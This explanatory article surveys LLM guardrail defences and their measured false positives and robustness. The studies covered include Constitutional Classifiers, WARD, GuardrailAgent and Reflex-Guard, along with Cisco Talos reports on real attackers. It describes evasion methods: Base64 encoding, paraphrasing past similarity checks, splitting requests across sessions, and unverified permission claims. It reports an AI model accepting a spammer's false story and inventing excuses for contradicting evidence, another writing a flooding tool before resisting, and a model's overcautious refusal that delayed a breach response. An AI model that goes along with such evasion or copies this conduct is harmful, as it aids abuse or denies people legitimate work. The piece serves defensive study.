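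Sharma and colleagues put robustness first when they designed Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers prototype and set its thresholds, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 3,800 refusals per million conversations. A guardrail that covers more topics has more chances to be wrong. When they applied the same improvements to the prototype's wider set of rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

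The errors also affect some users more than others. A chemistry student may trigger a weapons classifier every week, while someone who asks for recipes rarely will.

Some designers try to reduce false positives in the score itself. *SelfGrader* asks an LLM to grade each prompt twice, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign, on a scale from 0 to 9. With equal weights, the final score is

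½ × malicious grade + ½ × (9 − benign grade)

A history student's question about famous poisonings might get a malicious grade of 6 because of its vocabulary, but a benign grade of 7 because of its purpose. A guardrail with a threshold of 5 would block the question based on the malicious grade alone, but would let it through based on the combined score of 4.

### Decoding the text first

A guardrail can try to undo an attacker's disguise of a text before the detector scores it, a step called normalisation. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompts written in Base64, a common way of representing data as letters and digits. Its detector works on embeddings, and an encoded prompt's embedding resembles that of harmless text. The guardrail decoded any encoded passage it found, marked it as decoded and passed the plain version to the detector.

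With decoding, the detector caught all 100 encoded harmful prompts, up from 7 without it, and their average score rose from 0.09 to 0.63. Decoding added less than a tenth of a millisecond per request, so users face almost no delay.

But the test used a fixed set of prompts in a format the guardrail had been built to decode. Ahmed and colleagues tested their own system, and they acknowledge that they didn't try paraphrased attacks, which contain nothing to decode, or an attacker who knew the detector. An attacker who knows which formats a guardrail handles can choose another one, and the cryptographic results of Ball and colleagues suggest that a fast filter can't undo every disguise.

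Normalisation can also create false positives, since people paste encoded data into chatbots for ordinary reasons, such as debugging a program. Reflex-Guard's figures don't show how often this happens, because they are hard to reconcile. The detector reportedly blocked none of 2,000 harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.03, but a version with a different classifier on the same embeddings blocked 5.4% at 0.25, even though a higher threshold should normally block fewer. The decoding result doesn't depend on these figures and is probably sound.

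### Training on fresh attacks

In adversarial training, developers generate new attacks against the detector while they train it and add the successful ones to the training data, so that it doesn't learn to recognise only old attacks.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, used this method to protect web agents, which are LLMs that browse and act on websites for a user. Their detector checks both a page's code and a picture of the page for hidden instructions. The training repeats a cycle:

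1. An attacker model writes an injection for a particular page, drawing on a record of what worked and failed before.
2. A second model, the validator, rejects the injection if it no longer serves the attacker's goal or looks out of place on the page.
3. The detector judges the injections that remain.
4. The developers train the detector on those it missed, and the attacker starts again on the updated detector.

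Without the validator, the attacker model could "succeed" by writing harmless text, which would teach the detector to flag harmless text as malicious. During training, the detector gets full reward for a correct verdict that also locates the injection, and half the reward for a correct verdict alone.

An earlier stage of training covered injections that try to influence the detector's verdict. Before that stage, the larger of WARD's two versions caught 17% of these attacks in the hardest test. Afterwards it caught all of them, even though their wording wasn't in the training data.

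Cao and colleagues ran two adaptive tests. In the first, the attacker from training targeted websites that the detector hadn't seen, with up to ten attempts per case instead of five. It succeeded in almost no cases within five attempts, and in between 3% and 6% within ten. This is encouraging, but the detector had trained against the same kind of attacker, and ten attempts is a low limit. The searches by Nasr and colleagues typically took 21 to 46 queries to beat the detectors they tested, so a limit of ten would have made those detectors look stronger too.

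The second test is more convincing. It used PIArena, an attack framework from another group, on 1,700 cases that involved answering questions, summarising documents and writing code, none of which resemble the web pages in WARD's training. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against WARD, compared with 92% against Meta's Prompt Guard and 46% against Data Sentinel. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't measure how many harmless documents of these kinds WARD would block.

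On 802 ordinary web tasks, WARD wrongly flagged about 20 of the agent's 7,605 steps, and the agent completed two or three fewer tasks as a result. WARD runs alongside the agent and finishes first, so the user doesn't wait for it. WARD's developers ran all of these tests themselves, and outsiders have broken other defences, including JBShield, that did well in their developers' adaptive tests.

### Combining checks that fail differently

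If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second catches nothing new. An attacker also has to get the same input past both detectors, and a change that lowers one detector's score may raise the other's.

*GuardrailAgent* tests this directly. The system runs two checks on each input prompt. The first compares the prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and blocks it if it is too similar. The second asks an LLM whether the prompt uses any of the strategies described in summaries of 30 research papers. The developers had another LLM replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds per prompt, until the prompt no longer resembled the known jailbreaks.

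| | Unaltered prompts | Paraphrased to beat the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | – | 232 (16.1%) |
| Passed both input checks | 6.9% | 48 (3.3%) |
| Also jailbroke the model | 4.9% | 20 (1.4%) |

Paraphrasing got 232 prompts past the first check, but the second check caught 184 of them. Fewer prompts passed both checks after paraphrasing than before. Of the prompts that passed both, 42% of the paraphrased ones jailbroke the model, compared with about 71% of the unaltered ones. The developers suggest that paraphrasing removed wording the jailbreak needed, which fits the pattern in other searches that reward only evasion.

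Paraphrasing need not leave an attacker worse off, because they could send the original whenever it already passed. The 6.9% is therefore a minimum. The attack adapted only to the first check, and an attacker who received feedback from both would be a much harder test. The model under attack, ChatGLM3-6B, was an old one that the developers chose for its weak safety training.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, found something similar in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that combines many detectors. One detector looks for a sudden change of writing style within a text, which could mean someone has inserted an instruction. An adaptive attack cut that detector's success from 100% to 0%, but the full set of detectors still caught all 20 altered texts, or 14 without its machine-learning classifier. The attack again targeted a single detector, and Munirathinam was testing his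 own tool on very few examples.

Adding checks to a guardrail usually increases false positives. If the guardrail blocks every prompt that any check flags, two checks that each flag 1% of harmless prompts will together block up to 2%. One of the detectors that Munirathinam added raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on harmless prompts written to contain suspicious words.

GuardrailAgent wrongly blocked 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts. One asked for a one-day itinerary in Rome, in the voice of a travel guide. The similarity check had matched it to an entry in its collection of known jailbreaks, but the published excerpt of that entry is also just a request for a travel itinerary, so some of the false positives may come from poorly labelled data. The checks also cost about $0.009 for a prompt that goes through both the input and output sides, or $9,000 for a million prompts. Together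 with delays of several seconds, this would rule the system out for many services.

Averaging scores can avoid the build-up of false positives. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, with a separate classifier that reads the text. To compare systems fairly, they set each one to refuse 0.1% of real chats. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the combination let through fewer attacks than either part alone. It also did better than a pair of text classifiers, even though a text classifier uses far more computing power than a probe. This is probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. The attacks were recorded beforehand, so nobody was adapting to the combination.

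### Judging the answer together with the question

An attacker who disguises a request may still need the model to write out the forbidden content, so a guardrail that misses the request can still catch the response. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attack prompts from human testers, 14% succeeded against a model protected only by its safety training. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

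For the human test behind those prompts, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its questions about weapons. The attacks were adaptive, since people could change their approach after each failure. The testers also learned which of their submitted answers had enough detail to count, which a real attacker wouldn't.

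Human testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, with a best estimate of 4,720. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Another version added only 0.38% to refusals and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues tested that version on prepared attacks, not with the human testers. It stopped over 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% therefore come from different systems and don't together describe the performance of either.

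Exchange classifiers, which judge the answer in light of the question, also help when a prompt splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that such requests often become detectable once the model starts to answer, because the model puts the pieces back together. The classifier can then catch a request that it couldn't have pieced together from the prompt alone.

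Researchers had people attack four successive systems. They counted a jailbreak as "serious" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts per jailbreak | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
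| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. The system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older guardrail. If the older one added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the new one would add less than 1%, although the systems aren't identical. Most of the saving came from two-stage screening and more efficient classifiers, which cut compute to 28% of the older guardrail's. Adding the probe cut it to 3.5%, because the probe screens all the traffic with almost no extra compute and sends only about 5.5% of it to the more compute-intensive classifier. Fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges are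 refused, so most users whose requests look suspicious at first never notice.

The differences in robustness are less certain than the differences in cost. At the oldest system's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Chance could also easily explain the final system's advantage over the two before it. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

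Paid testers aren't the most capable attackers either. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated attack in the later study by Zhu and colleagues also got past Anthropic's deployed classifier almost every time. Exchange classifiers have made attacks take more effort, but a skilled attacker can still succeed.

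### Monitoring across requests

Attackers leave a record of failed attempts as they search for an attack that works. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, a few dozen queries were usually enough, but testers needed tens of thousands of attempts for each serious jailbreak of Anthropic's systems. A guardrail that evaluates each request separately doesn't take earlier failures into account, so the attacker can keep trying until something passes.

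The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that an automated attack needed 660,000 queries against one system and raised many flags, so account-level detection could stop attacks that individual checks miss.

One simple way to monitor a user is to keep a running average of their detection scores:

new average = w × latest score + (1 − w) × old average

where w sets how quickly old scores fade. Suppose w is 0.2, the guardrail normally blocks scores above 0.7, and it lowers that threshold to 0.5 for anyone whose average exceeds 0.5. An attacker who starts from zero and sends nine prompts that each score 0.6 passes every time, but their average climbs to 0.52. The tenth prompt also scores 0.6, and the guardrail blocks it. A user whose prompts usually score 0.05 keeps the normal threshold and isn't affected by one unlucky phrase.

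Munirathinam's prompt-shield includes a tracker that works on this principle. In a test, after ten attempts just below the threshold, it blocked a later attempt from the same source that it would otherwise have passed. The test shows that the mechanism runs as intended, but gives little evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to avoid it.

Counting each user's flags can separate attackers from ordinary users much better than a single flag can. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month will get half a flag on average, and if the errors are independent, about one such user in 5,800 will get five or more. An attacker who sends 1,000 prompts and has 5% of them flagged will get 50 flags.

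However, the errors cluster around certain people, so they aren't independent. The earlier Anthropic system wrongly flagged 3.4% of chemistry questions. At that rate, a chemist who asked 1,000 of them would be flagged about 34 times and look much like the attacker. A service that acts on flag counts therefore needs some way to tell specialists from persistent attackers, such as having a person read the conversations.

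Monitoring users raises privacy concerns because the service has to keep some record of what they do. A running average requires only one number per user, while human review requires the conversations themselves. As a compromise, GuardrailAgent proposes that guardrails that learn from missed attacks store summaries or embeddings of those attacks instead of users' prompts.

Monitoring also works better against the person who finds a jailbreak than against people who reuse it, because finding one may take 100,000 attempts, while reusing a published one might take only one attempt.

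### Withholding scores and banning accounts

A service can also make failed attempts less informative by withholding the detection scores that most word-level algorithms rely on. It can return only "passed" or "blocked" to the person sending prompts and still give the scores to the business running the application, which needs them to choose a threshold and investigate complaints.

Withholding information probably slows automated searches more than it stops them. The contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues succeeded without scores, and attackers can also practise on a detector they have downloaded, which helped somewhat in the transfer test by Hackett and colleagues. Withholding information also makes things harder for honest users, who can't tell from a bare refusal whether to reword the question, give more context or give up.

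Munirathinam assumes that attackers can read prompt-shield's code and know its thresholds, but can't see what an individual installation has recorded, such as the running averages for each source. Attackers therefore can't test attacks against that record on their own computers. The record also seems likely to stay secret longer than the detector's design.

Banning an account after repeated flags forces an attacker to get another one, which matters if the search needs hundreds of thousands of queries. It matters less if new accounts are free or the attacker uses someone else's. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the hackers studied by Talos, Cisco's security research group, appeared to be using compromised business accounts and access keys. Banning such an account would also cut off the business it belongs to.

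Prompt injection creates a similar problem. If a courier's email contains a hidden instruction, the account that triggers the flag belongs to the customer who received it. Banning that customer would punish the victim, so the service would have to track the sender or website that supplied the instruction. The service could still detect an attacker who first tests injections on their own account.

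### What real attackers have been doing

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis, suggests that many attackers don't need to work hard to evade guardrails, although most research on evasion assumes an attacker who is willing to. Talos researchers collected prompt logs that malicious users of tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had accidentally exposed online. Most of the time, users claimed that they had permission or owned the equipment, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks.

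In one case, a man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages would mislead them. He replied that they were former users of his own site. The model accepted this without evidence and dropped its objection. The file names contradicted his story, but the model made up an explanation for them.

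Other users described their work as a security exercise or split it across several sessions so that no single request revealed its purpose. One group avoided refusals by describing its tasks in neutral terms, which comes closest to the evasion that researchers study. Models sometimes resisted, though one did so only after writing the basic version of a user's tool for flooding websites with traffic. Another user switched from a model that refused to one without safety training, where neither guardrails nor account bans have any effect.

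Cisco Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their logs, and attackers who take more care may use different methods. The analysis also uses "guardrails" for any safeguard, without separating a model's own refusals from an outside detector's decisions, so it doesn't show how often these prompts would have passed a good input classifier. Attackers have little reason to use sophisticated evasion while a plain claim works, but they may turn to it if such claims stop working.

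Honest security testers make the same claims as attackers who lie, and ask for the same help, so even a better detector couldn't tell from the text who is lying. A service could instead verify who its users are and what they are authorised to do. Testers would have the inconvenience of verification once, but they wouldn't be refused repeatedly.

Stricter refusals would make things worse for those testers and for people defending against an attack. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. The refusal seems to have come from the model's built-in safeguards, but an overly strict external guardrail could have had the same effect, since forensic data from an attack looks a lot like the attack itself.

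Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that organisations should be able to choose guardrails that suit their work. That makes sense for a security team whose identity the provider has checked. But if any customer could loosen the guardrail just by asking, the provider would be accepting another unverified claim of permission.
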